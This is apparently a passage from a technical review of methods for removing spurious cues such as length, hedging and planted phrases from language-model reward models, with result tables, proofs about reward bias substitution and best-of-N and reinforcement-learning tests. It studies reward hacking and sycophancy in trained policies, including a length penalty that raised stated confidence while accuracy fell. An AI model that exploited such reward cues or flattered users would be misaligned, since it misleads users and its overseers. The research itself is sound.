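On Yelp, both penalties reduced bias and greatly improved accuracy. On IMDB, the conditional penalty reduced bias the most but left accuracy close to the 50% expected from guessing. A policy that guesses also has no bias toward the concept, so low bias is only meaningful alongside good accuracy.

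The penalties also reduced discrimination in decisions about people of different ages, races and genders. The average discrimination coefficient was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one.

### Learning a representation without the cue

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) remove the cue before they train the reward model. They assume that hidden factors generate each text, and call a factor spurious if it depends on a cue label $S$. They prove that a model which reproduces the joint distribution of texts and labels can recover all the information in the other factors if the spurious factors vary enough with $S$, which needs only two values.

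An encoder turns each text into two groups of variables, and a decoder reconstructs the text from both. The training loss penalises dependence between the first group and $S$, measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which can also detect nonlinear relationships. A small reward network receives only the first group.

The guarantee depends on this definition of "spurious". If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness depends on the length label and counts as spurious, so the reward network would lose that information even if the method worked perfectly. The proof also assumes an ideal fit to the data. In a simulation with known factors, the learned variables and the true ones predicted each other with an average $R^2$ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

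A second theorem does not require cue labels. It shows that the factors that influence all annotators can be recovered from the ratings of several annotators, if no spurious factor influences every one of them. A widely shared preference for length could violate that condition. The text experiments use cue labels, so they do not test this version.

Ng and colleagues trained reward models on data with a planted cue, then tested them on fixed pairs in which the cue was less reliable or pointed the wrong way. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy, in percent, across these tests.

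| Reward model | Planted agreement phrase | Product concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 31 |
| MMD penalty | 54 | 34 |
| Ng and colleagues' method | 63 | 60 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

The method was the most robust, but 60% is still weak for a choice between two responses. The encoder builds on BERT, a small language model from 2018, so these results are weak evidence about modern reward models. Ng and colleagues report no results for trained policies.

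### Penalising mutual information

Li and colleagues' own method, released in December 2025, needs one label $b_i$ for each preference pair, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one. It penalises the mutual information between this label and $\Delta h_i$, the difference between the two responses' final hidden states. Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent. A small classifier $q$ predicts $b_i$ from $\Delta h_i$, and training alternates between improving the classifier and updating the reward model to rank the pairs correctly while making $b_i$ harder to predict.

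For a batch of $B$ pairs, the estimated mutual information is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_j \log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big]$$

and the reward model minimises $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \lambda \hat I$. The first term is high when the classifier predicts the pair's own label well, and the second measures how well the same prediction fits labels from across the batch. If the two labels are equally common and the classifier always gives the correct one a probability of 90%, $\hat I$ is about 1.10. If it always answers 50%, $\hat I$ is zero. The score is computed from the hidden states, so it cannot contain more information about the cue than they do.

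At the standard setting of $\lambda = 1$, the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Raising $\lambda$ to 10 had a much larger effect. Hard accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4%, but Easy accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% and Normal accuracy from 73.6% to 71.3%. RewardBench accuracy also fell substantially. Li and colleagues therefore used $\lambda = 1$ in their main experiments, which left a wide gap between Easy and Hard accuracy.

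They also tested cues other than length on fixed pairs. They planted an agreement phrase in 80% of the training pairs, usually in the chosen response, and then added it to rejected test responses. The penalty raised accuracy on these altered test pairs from 79.7% to 86.2%.

For formatting, they planted false preferences for bold text and lists in 2.1% of the training pairs. The ordinary reward model preferred the bold version of a response 89.0% of the time, and the penalty reduced this to 51.2%. Deleting the planted pairs worked as well, at 49.0%, but accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points on all four RewardBench subsets. Deleting so few false labels should not lower accuracy that much, so differences of several points between these training runs may be partly due to chance.

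Results from penalising length and the planted phrase together give some evidence that retraining can improve a reward model more than editing it does. With the phrase planted in 40% of the training pairs, the combined penalty raised accuracy on RM-Bench from 39.9% to 46.9% on Hard and from 72.8% to 75.1% on Normal, while Easy fell by 1.1 points. With the phrase in 80% of pairs, Hard rose by 7.6 points and Normal by 2.0, while Easy fell by 0.3. Editing with SteerRM produced a similar average gain on Hard, but it lowered Easy more and did not improve Normal.

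A weaker style bias alone should not raise Normal accuracy, so the retrained models seem to have judged content better. Part of the accuracy gain may come from undoing damage caused by the planted phrase, which the ordinary reward models had also learned. Penalising length alone barely changed Normal accuracy in the first setting but raised it by 2.1 points in the second.

Length is the only cue for which Li and colleagues trained policies. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against their reward model, which shortened the average response on a set of difficult user prompts from 754 tokens to 679. A language-model judge preferred the new policy to the baseline 54.3% of the time. In a separate length-adjusted comparison with GPT-4, the policy's win rate was 19.7%, compared with 13.2% for a policy trained against a Skywork reward model. This is good evidence that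 the policy did not succeed merely by writing more.

Average accuracy on nine standard benchmarks also rose, from 62.8% to 66.2%. About three-quarters of that gain came from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 55.9%. Reinforcement learning on 20,000 general prompts is unlikely to teach a model so many facts, so the TriviaQA gain probably came from a change in how the policy presents its answers.

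Li and colleagues also added the penalty to direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The policy's win rate against its starting point rose from 44.1% to 49.1%, and its average response shortened from 701 to 685 tokens.

### Labels, compute and reversibility

Getting labels is a bigger obstacle to retraining than compute. As with external corrections, the problem is that flattery, unlike length, is hard to label automatically. The sycophancy experiments avoided this problem by planting a fixed phrase. A developer might have to label tens of thousands of pairs to remove real sycophancy the same way, whereas SteerRM needed only 500 pairs for Markdown.

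Li and colleagues' penalty adds a modest amount of compute, increasing the reward model's training time on eight GPUs from 50 minutes to 67. SteerRM adds computation every time the reward model scores a response, so retraining can use less compute overall if the reward model is used heavily. Building a projection into a linear score head uses less compute than either method.

Edits are easier to adjust than training-time methods. A developer can weaken a projection, restore an SAE feature or change a SARM weight in seconds, for example when the task calls for long, detailed answers. Changing $\lambda$ in any training-time method requires another training run, so searching for the right strength takes a lot of compute, and the results at $\lambda = 10$ show how much harm a poor choice can do.

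Studies of trained policies provide direct evidence for retraining, but mostly for length and planted cues. *Beyond Reward Hacking* compares its method with length penalties, and Li and colleagues compare theirs with length penalties and other forms of retraining. Neither tests an internal edit, so their results do not show how much of the improvement could have been achieved by applying a projection or ablating a few features in the same reward model.

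## Preference accuracy after an edit and what it cannot show

Most evidence that an internal edit leaves a reward model usable comes from preference accuracy on a public benchmark. Projection hardly changes this accuracy, but accuracy depends only on how the reward model orders a fixed set of responses. Policy training also depends on the size of the scores, and the policy generates responses that the benchmark doesn't contain.

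### RewardBench 2 after projection

Fein and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 after removing the directions for each cue separately and after removing all of them at once. The table gives percentages.

| Directions removed | DeBERTa | Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | Skywork-Qwen-8B | AllenAI-Llama-8B | Skywork-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 69.8 | 85.4 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| Length | 24.2 | 69.0 | 85.4 | 77.9 | 89.5 |
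| Position | 24.3 | 69.9 | 85.3 | 79.1 | 89.4 |
| Hedging | 24.2 | 69.9 | 86.0 | 79.6 | 89.3 |
| Stated confidence | 24.1 | 69.9 | 85.5 | 79.2 | 89.4 |
| All four | 25.6 | 68.1 | 85.4 | 77.9 | 88.9 |

The reported five-model average accuracy falls from 70.1% to 69.3% for length and for position, and stays at 70.1% for hedging. Averaging the rounded figures in the table gives slightly different results for position (69.6%) and hedging (69.8%), but the differences are too small to matter. No single model loses more than about two percentage points.

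DeBERTa makes the average less informative because its accuracy was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so an edit could hardly lower it. Without DeBERTa, the average still falls only slightly, from 81.1% to 80.5% after the length edit and to 80.1% after the combined edit.

The unedited models also score higher here than in the results Malik and colleagues published with the benchmark. Skywork-Llama-8B scores 89.4% instead of 84.1%, and AllenAI-Llama-8B scores 79.8% instead of 72.8%. This is probably because the scores were averaged differently. Malik and colleagues weight all domains equally. Weighting their domain scores by the number of prompts would give 88.7% and 78.7%, close to Fein and colleagues' figures.

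Averaging over prompts makes damage in a small domain harder to see. Mathematics has 183 of the 1,865 prompts, so it counts for about 10% of the average instead of the 17% it would have if all domains were weighted equally. AllenAI-Llama-8B's overall loss of 1.9 points could therefore be a slight decline in every domain or a loss of about 19 points in mathematics alone.

### The non-inferiority test

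Fein and colleagues support their claim that the edits do no serious harm with a non-inferiority test. An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that nothing changed, so a small study can fail to find a loss simply because it has too little data. A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that the edit costs at least some margin $\delta$. If the measured loss is $d$ and its standard error is $s$, the test computes

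$$t = \frac{\delta - d}{s}$$

and a large value is evidence that the true loss is smaller than $\delta$. Fein and colleagues set $\delta$ at five percentage points, and every edit passed on the five-model average with $p < 0.001$.

The test's weakness is its five-point margin, which was chosen because it was roughly the spread among the top five models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. In Malik and colleagues' results, the top five range from 84.1% to 79.5%, so an edit that took the best reward model down to fifth place could pass. The spread among leading models shows how closely they compete, which has little to do with how much accuracy a developer can accept losing.

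The test is close to meaningless for DeBERTa, because replacing all its scores with random numbers would lower its expected accuracy by only 1.4 points. With this many prompts, the standard error of that comparison would also be about 1.4 points, so $t$ would be about 2.5 and the random scores would usually count as non-inferior.

The measured losses are better evidence than the test. No edit lowers the preference accuracy of Skywork-Qwen-8B or Skywork-Llama-8B by more than half a point. Removing the length direction lowers AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference accuracy by 1.9 points but raises its accuracy on verbose correct answers by 19 points, a trade-off many developers would accept.

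### Smaller scores with the same rankings

The edits changed the size of the scores much more than their order. The table gives the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, and the accuracy, before and after a combined edit. Fein and colleagues removed the length, position and hedging directions for both measurements, and also removed the directions for stated confidence when measuring accuracy.

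| Model | Average gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3.65 → 2.95 | 69.8 → 68.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 10.68 → 5.52 | 85.4 → 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 2.81 → 2.54 | 79.8 → 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 20.22 → 5.00 | 89.4 → 88.9% |

Skywork-Llama-8B's gap between the average scores of preferred and rejected responses shrank by three-quarters, and even the larger edit lowered its accuracy by only half a point. Fein and colleagues regard the narrowing as a sign of success, because spurious cues had been inflating some scores and deflating others. That may be right for part of the narrowing. But removing the hedging direction alone cut the gap from 20.22 to 5.23, while accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. About 15 points of the gap therefore depended on that one direction. Preferred responses on RewardBench 2 are the correct, safe or relevant ones, and it would be surprising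 if they differed from the rejected ones mainly in how much they hedge. The direction probably also carries much information about quality. Accuracy barely fell because other directions carry much of the same information.

Best-of-N selection depends only on which response scores highest, but the size of the scores matters in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the exact solution depends on the score only through $r/\beta$. If an edit shrank every score to a quarter of its size, training with $\beta = 0.05$ would give the same policy as training on the original scores with $\beta = 0.2$. Real edits do not shrink all scores equally, so this describes only part of their effect.

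When an edit shrinks a reward model's scores, comparing policies trained with and without the edit at the same KL coefficient $\beta$ can be misleading. The policy trained on the smaller scores stays closer to its reference model, so it improves less and tends to show less of every cue the reward model favours, including cues the edit did not target. A researcher who measured only the targeted cue could credit the edit with a reduction that came from weaker optimisation.

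Lamparth and colleagues suggest rescaling the edited scores to separate the two effects. Let $\alpha$ be the root-mean-square of the original scores divided by that of the edited scores $r'$, and write $\pi^\star_\beta(r)$ for the exact solution with score $r$ and coefficient $\beta$. Then

$$\pi^\star_\beta(r') = \pi^\star_{\alpha\beta}(\alpha r')$$

Training on $\alpha r'$ with the original $\beta$ removes the change in overall scale, so any remaining difference should come from the change in what the reward model rewards.

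An edit can also make the scores larger. In one of the paper's examples, the score is half of cue 1 plus cue 2 plus quality. Responses with more of cue 1 tend to have less of the other two, so cue 1 cancels some of their variation. Removing it raises the mean square of the score from 1.25 to 2, and training then pushes the policy harder than before.

The root-mean-square is an imperfect measure of the scores' scale, because adding ten to every score raises it without affecting training. Subtracting each prompt's average score first would fix this. Some training algorithms divide the scores in each batch by their standard deviation, which partly reverses any shrinkage caused by an edit, so how much a change in scale affects training depends on the algorithm.

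A benchmark based on rankings cannot detect a change in the scale of the rewards. Even the Ties domain of RewardBench 2, which compares the sizes of gaps, would give the same result if all the gaps shrank by the same factor.

### How an edit can redirect a policy

Preference accuracy predicts training results inconsistently, even for unedited reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after reinforcement learning. RewardBench 2 does better, and Malik and colleagues report that its scores correlate strongly with best-of-N performance. They also found that policies can perform much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, so the highest-scoring reward model is not always the best for training.

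Lamparth and colleagues argue in a May 2026 paper that editing a reward model creates a new problem, which they call reward bias substitution. Cues are correlated with one another and with quality. When an edit removes the reward for one cue, training pushes the policy toward other sources of reward, and its outputs may then contain more of another spurious cue.

Their standard edit fits the score as a weighted sum of the cues over some benchmark data, then subtracts the targeted cue's fitted contribution from the score. Refitting the edited score on the same data therefore gives that cue a weight of zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so a check that the score no longer depends on the cue in those data is bound to succeed. Projection does not follow this procedure exactly, but it also removes a contribution that researchers estimated from a particular set of examples.

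To classify the effects of an edit, Lamparth and colleagues compare two policies, the exact solutions for the original and the edited reward at the same $\beta$. They write $\Delta J$ for the change in average true reward and $\Delta_j$ for the change in the average amount of cue $j$. For a spurious cue that the edit did not target, $\Delta_j$ is the off-target drift.

| True reward | No off-target drift | Off-target drift |
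|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They then prove two theorems. The first is that no measure computed from benchmark data alone can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Such measures include preference accuracy, win rates, correlations between score and length, and any combination of these. The theorem holds even if the benchmark lists the true reward of every response.

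The second theorem states that researchers can identify the outcome if they also have responses from the two policies and know the true reward of those responses and which cues are spurious. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since $\Delta J$ and $\Delta_j$ are averages over the policies' responses. The theorem specifies what to measure, but it doesn't make true reward easier to measure for open-ended questions, where developers need reward models most.

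### Four policies, one benchmark

The proof of the first theorem uses an example simple enough to work by hand. Three numbers describe each response: the amount of cue 1, the amount of cue 2, and quality. The true reward equals quality. The reward model's score is the sum of all three numbers, and the edit removes cue 1, so the edited score is cue 2 plus quality. In the benchmark data, the three numbers are independent, each with mean zero and variance one.

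The reference policy's responses have the same means and variances, but its three numbers can be correlated. Let $s_{12}$ be the covariance of cue 1 with cue 2 and $s_{13}$ the covariance of cue 1 with quality. Cue 2 and quality are uncorrelated. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix and the score of a response $y$ is $c^\top y$, the trained policy is

$$\pi^\star(y) \propto \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\,y^\top \Sigma^{-1} y + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,c^\top y\Big)$$

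Completing the square shows that the distribution after training is still normal, with its mean shifted to $\Sigma c/\beta$ and its covariance unchanged.

Before the edit, $c = (1, 1, 1)$. The policy's average is $(1 + s_{12})/\beta$ for cue 2 and $(1 + s_{13})/\beta$ for quality. After the edit, $c = (0, 1, 1)$ and both averages are $1/\beta$. The changes are therefore

$$\Delta_2 = -\frac{s_{12}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta J = -\frac{s_{13}}{\beta}$$

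The reward model rewarded cue 1, so training also increased any feature that tended to occur with cue 1 in the reference policy's responses. Once the reward model stops rewarding cue 1, the policy loses that extra increase. With $\beta = 1$, four reference policies give four different outcomes.

| $s_{12}$ | $s_{13}$ | Average cue 2 | Average true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
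| 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 → 1 | 1.1 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

If cue 1 is length, the top row shows a policy whose answers get worse as they get longer, so rewarding length had been lowering quality. The policy in the bottom row writes better answers when they are longer, and their quality falls once the edit removes the reward for length. The benchmark results are the same in every row because the reward model, the edit and the benchmark are the same.

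### Testing the argument

In the two rows with off-target drift, cue 2 falls from 1.5 to 1, so the policy shows less of this spurious cue instead of shifting toward it. Most people would count that as a bonus, but Lamparth and colleagues define any change in another spurious cue as redirection. In the third row, true reward falls because cue 1 was correlated with quality, and it would fall by the same amount if cue 2 had not changed.

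The theorem holds despite this objection. Changing $s_{12}$ from 0.5 to −0.5 in both rows makes cue 2 rise from 0.5 to 1 and changes nothing else. The benchmark still does not distinguish the rows, and the word "substitution" now fits. A definition that counted only increases would have its own drawback, because for some cues, such as hedging, a decrease can be harmful.

Negative covariances of this kind do occur. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average than those that did not, after controlling for the model and the post. By the formula, an edit that removed the reward for length would increase endorsement. But the evidence is mixed. When they asked the models for a simple verdict instead, they found no reliable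 association with length, and a length penalty in their reinforcement learning run made the policy more confident but not measurably more sycophantic.

The definitions also ignore what happens to the targeted cue. In one simulation, the score includes cue 1 and its square, so the effect of cue 1 depends on how much of it a response already has. When the benchmark responses average zero on cue 1, its fitted weight is 1, and subtracting it results in harmful substitution. When they average −1.5, the fitted weight is −1.4, so subtracting it adds 1.4 points to the score per unit of the cue. By the simulation's formulas, the policy then has about 0.7 units more of cue 1 than before. Because cue 1 is positively correlated with quality in this reference policy, true reward rises by 0.14, and the edit counts as a contaminated success even though it increased the cue it was meant to remove.

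Lamparth and colleagues use this simulation to show that the outcome can depend on the data used to estimate the edit. This matters in practice for projection, because removing a length direction estimated from mathematics solutions is a different edit from removing one estimated from open-ended answers.

The first theorem also requires the benchmark data to differ from the reference policy's responses. If the benchmark consisted of responses sampled from the reference policy, researchers could predict the effect of training without doing any. For any property $f$ of a response to a given prompt,

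$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[f] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[f\,e^{r/\beta}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

so they could give each sampled response the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ and compute the averages for both policies. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception, and add that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely writes. That happens quickly. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, then at $\beta = 0.5$ a thousand weighted responses are worth only about 18 ordinary ones. At $\beta = 0.05$ a single response would dominate the average.

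Existing benchmarks do not fall under the exception. The responses in RewardBench 2 come from 20 different models and from people, and in some domains the models were told to make mistakes, so the responses as a whole do not resemble the output of any single policy.

The theorem shows that identical benchmark results can accompany different outcomes, but not how often they do. Its four reference policies were chosen to show this, and the correlations in real policies may be more alike. Preference accuracy is still useful for finding damage. Subtracting the average Markdown difference left several reward models near chance on RM-Bench, which was enough to reject that edit without training a policy. High accuracy after an edit rules out that kind of failure but doesn't show whether the edit helps.

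### What to report

Lamparth and colleagues propose that anyone who claims to have removed a bias from a reward model should do four things:

1. Use the edited reward model for best-of-N selection or a short reinforcement learning run, and report the changes in true reward and in the cues.
2. Measure cues that the edit did not target, at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the scale of the scores before and after the edit.
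4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families, and check that the edit does not depend on score offsets that vary only by prompt.

The third item is the easiest to adopt because it uses only the scores that a benchmark run already produces. It also affects how to interpret the second item. An edit that only halved every score would change the average amount of nearly every cue in the trained policy's outputs, and these changes would all count as off-target drift unless the researchers rescaled the scores first.

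Sampling noise creates a similar problem, because measured drift is never exactly zero. Lamparth and colleagues therefore count a change only if it exceeds a tolerance based on its standard error. With three independent cues and a 5% error rate for each, an edit that caused no drift would still appear to cause drift about 14% of the time. They accept these false alarms to miss less real drift. A very large study would detect drifts too small to matter, so a tolerance based on the size of the effect would suit it better.

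Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published attempts to remove biases from preference learning and found none that reported enough to establish success. Twelve showed a gain in true reward on a policy's own responses but did not measure the other cues, thirteen did not measure true reward on such responses, and five found that true reward fell in at least one setting. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both this survey and the projection study, and in the survey they apply the same standard to their own earlier method. The projection study reports score gaps and a best-of-N test for length, but not whether the selected responses became more confident or more sycophantic.

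## Choosing responses and training policies with an edited reward model

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model only to compare responses that the policy already writes to the same prompt. However flawed the scores are, the KL divergence between the selected responses and the policy's ordinary ones cannot exceed $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 3.2 for 64 responses. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, so it can move the policy toward responses that the policy almost never wrote before.

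How well a reward model selects responses is therefore only partial evidence of how well it will train a policy. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on increasingly noisy preference labels and optimised a policy against each one. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the original RewardBench and its policy's scores on the other reward models was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

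### Best-of-64 selection after projection

Fein and colleagues tested the length projection with best-of-N. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model picked one response before the edit and one after. The prompts were 807 GSM8K problems and 512 open-ended instructions from AlpacaEval, a test set for chat models.

For AlpacaEval, they replaced the length direction from mathematics solutions with their separate one for open-ended questions, which came from the same small model's answers to other AlpacaEval prompts. The GSM8K directions came from 512 other GSM8K problems. The tests therefore show whether an edit works on new prompts of the same kind, which is easier than transferring from mathematics to open-ended questions.

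Length bias here is the correlation between score and length among the 64 responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. For GSM8K, quality is the share of selected answers that are correct. For AlpacaEval, it is a length-controlled win rate. A language-model judge compares the response selected after the edit with the one selected before it, and a statistical adjustment removes the estimated effect of their difference in length. A win rate of 50% means the edit made no difference.

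| Reward model | AlpacaEval: correlation | AlpacaEval: win rate | GSM8K: correlation | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.005 | 54.4% | 0.297 → −0.005 | 32.8 → 36.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → 0.041 | 51.8% | −0.024 → −0.013 | 65.8 → 65.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → 0.032 | 51.7% | −0.005 → −0.008 | 71.9 → 71.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.011 | 46.2% | 0.030 → 0.001 | 71.5 → 71.3% |
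| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → 0.087 | 51.5% | 0.022 → −0.007 | 68.3 → 68.5% |
| **Average, ignoring signs** | 0.10 → 0.04 | 51.1% | 0.076 → 0.007 | 62.1 → 62.8% |

The edit reduced length bias on AlpacaEval in all five reward models, although about two-thirds of it remained in Skywork-Llama-8B. Four of the five then selected better responses according to the judge. The three Skywork models improved only slightly, by less than two points each.

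Fein and colleagues report all four gains as significant at the 0.001 level. For a gain of 1.5 points to reach that level, its standard error must be below half a point. The standard error of a simple win rate over 512 independent comparisons would be about 2.2 points. It would be smaller if both versions of a reward model often selected the same response, but the gap between the two standard errors is large enough that the reported significance should be treated with some caution.

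The improvement on GSM8K comes almost entirely from DeBERTa, which selected a correct answer on about 29 more problems after the edit. The other four reward models averaged about 69.4% both before and after, and none changed by more than one or two problems. They also had little length bias to remove. Their average correlation with length on GSM8K was only 0.02 before the edit, and the edit moved Skywork-Qwen-8B's very slightly away from zero.

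The same four models had penalised verbose solutions to GSM8K problems, but those solutions were rewrites that averaged 477 words. A policy may rarely produce such padding by itself, in which case a bias against it would have little effect on selection. The bias could matter more in reinforcement learning, which can change how much padding the policy writes.

### The reward model that selected worse responses

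For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the edit brought the AlpacaEval correlation close to zero, but the judge preferred the original selections. This was the only reward model that had favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval, so removing the bias meant scoring longer responses higher. Its original preference for shorter responses may have been partly justified, since long answers from a one-billion-parameter model can be repetitive or off topic.

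The direction may also have contained information about quality, because the long and short responses used to derive it differ in more than length. Removing the mathematics-based length direction had already lowered this model's RewardBench 2 score by 1.9 points.

Lamparth and colleagues present the same comparison as a re-evaluation of published methods. Their figures match the earlier ones, and the two papers share authors, so this is not an independent replication. They classify the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B as either overcorrection or harmful substitution, because nobody measured how the other cues changed. They leave open whether other cues also changed in the four successful cases, and note that results on GSM8K do not confirm the gains for three of them.

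They also propose repeating the selection at several weaker settings of the edit to help explain the failure. If some setting improves quality, the full edit was too strong. If none does, the edit is probably removing something useful at any strength. The published projection results use only the full strength.

Even a length-controlled win rate can vary with response length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which telling one model to write shorter or longer answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. An edit that changes the length of the selected responses could therefore move the win rate by a few points without changing their quality.

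### Why score calibration left the bias in place

The same tests included the score calibration from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts a fitted curve of score against length. Across all AlpacaEval responses pooled, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116.

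Suppose, for example, that two answers to a factual question have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two answers to an essay prompt have 500 and 600 words and both score 5. Length has no effect on the score within each prompt, but across all four answers longer ones score higher, and a straight-line fit attributes 0.94 points to every hundred words. Subtracting that amount removes the pooled correlation but puts the shorter answer 0.94 points ahead on both prompts, so best-of-N will select the shorter answer.

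| Reward model | AlpacaEval: correlation | AlpacaEval: win rate | GSM8K: correlation | GSM8K: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 50.4% | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8 → 32.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | 51.2% | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8 → 66.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | 48.2% | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9 → 71.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 48.7% | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5 → 67.9% |
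| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 50.1% | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3 → 68.3% |

After calibration, all four newer models favoured shorter responses on AlpacaEval, as in the example, but longer ones on GSM8K. A likely reason for the GSM8K result is that hard problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes downward and subtracting it rewards length.

Projection did better on average, with a mean win rate of 51.1% compared with 49.7% and GSM8K accuracy of 62.8% compared with 61.2%. But this doesn't show that editing activations is better than correcting scores, because the calibration curve was fitted to all prompts pooled together. The AlpacaEval directions came from long and short responses to the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancelled out. Fitting the curve after subtracting each prompt's average score and length would be a fairer test, and in the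 example above it would correctly leave the scores unchanged.

The tables also show that a correlation near zero does not guarantee better selections. Calibration gave Skywork-Qwen-0.6B the strongest length bias in the table, but the model's win rate still rose slightly. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, projection brought the correlation much closer to zero than calibration did but produced a lower win rate.

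### Training against a corrected reward model

None of the 30 works in Lamparth and colleagues' survey describes a policy trained by reinforcement learning against an internally edited reward model. Three of them use a trained reward model's activations to correct its scores: the projection study, Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty, and Song and colleagues' Causal Reward Adjustment. All three test the corrected scores with best-of-N or beam search.

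*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* tested an external correction in training by using its calibrated scores in direct preference optimisation. This raised the policy's length-controlled win rate over training with the original scores by about 9.5 points in two experiments with Llama 3 and about 7 points in two with Gemma 2. The same method had mixed effects in best-of-64 selection, so poor results in selection do not rule out good results in training. However, the reward models and policies were different, and nobody measured whether the trained policies became more confident or more sycophantic.

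Such measurements are rare in the surveyed works. Many report the length of their policies' responses, and one also reports how often its policy refused harmless requests, but none measured the policies' confidence. Balancing the training pairs by length was one of the clearest failures. The resulting policy averaged 125 tokens per response, down from 198 before reinforcement learning. A GPT-4o judge preferred it to the ordinary policy in 25% of comparisons and preferred the ordinary policy in 45%.

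The survey's count of five works with evidence of lower quality should be interpreted with some care. It includes two of the five, one of which is the projection study, because of the best-of-64 results above. For a third, Lamparth and colleagues estimate that a drop in win rate was significant, although the original researchers described it as not significant.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

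The closest training experiment to an internal edit is Lamparth and colleagues' own test of an external length penalty. It uses Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the projection experiments, and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, the policy, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote four responses. The reward model scored them, and the penalty subtracted $\lambda$ points for every hundred tokens. In its usual form, GRPO then compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $s$:

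$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Dividing by $s$ would offset much of the shrinkage that an internal edit can cause.

The researchers trained for 600 steps on varied user instructions with $\beta = 0.02$, using three values of $\lambda$ and four random seeds for each. They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right. To measure sycophancy, they recorded how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

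| Measure | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 192 | 204 (194–212) | 188 (181–195) | 170 (161–179) |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 (0.59–0.62) | 0.61 (0.59–0.63) | 0.62 (0.60–0.63) |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 (0.53–0.58) | 0.52 (0.47–0.57) | 0.41 (0.29–0.52) |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 (0.78–0.82) | 0.82 (0.80–0.83) | 0.84 (0.82–0.85) |
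| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 (0.52–0.64) | 0.65 (0.59–0.70) | 0.60 (0.54–0.66) |

The stronger penalty shortened responses as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. However, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by four points. Stated confidence also became less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones, as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these problems. The results show no reliable change in sycophancy, but the intervals are wide enough to include a change of several points.

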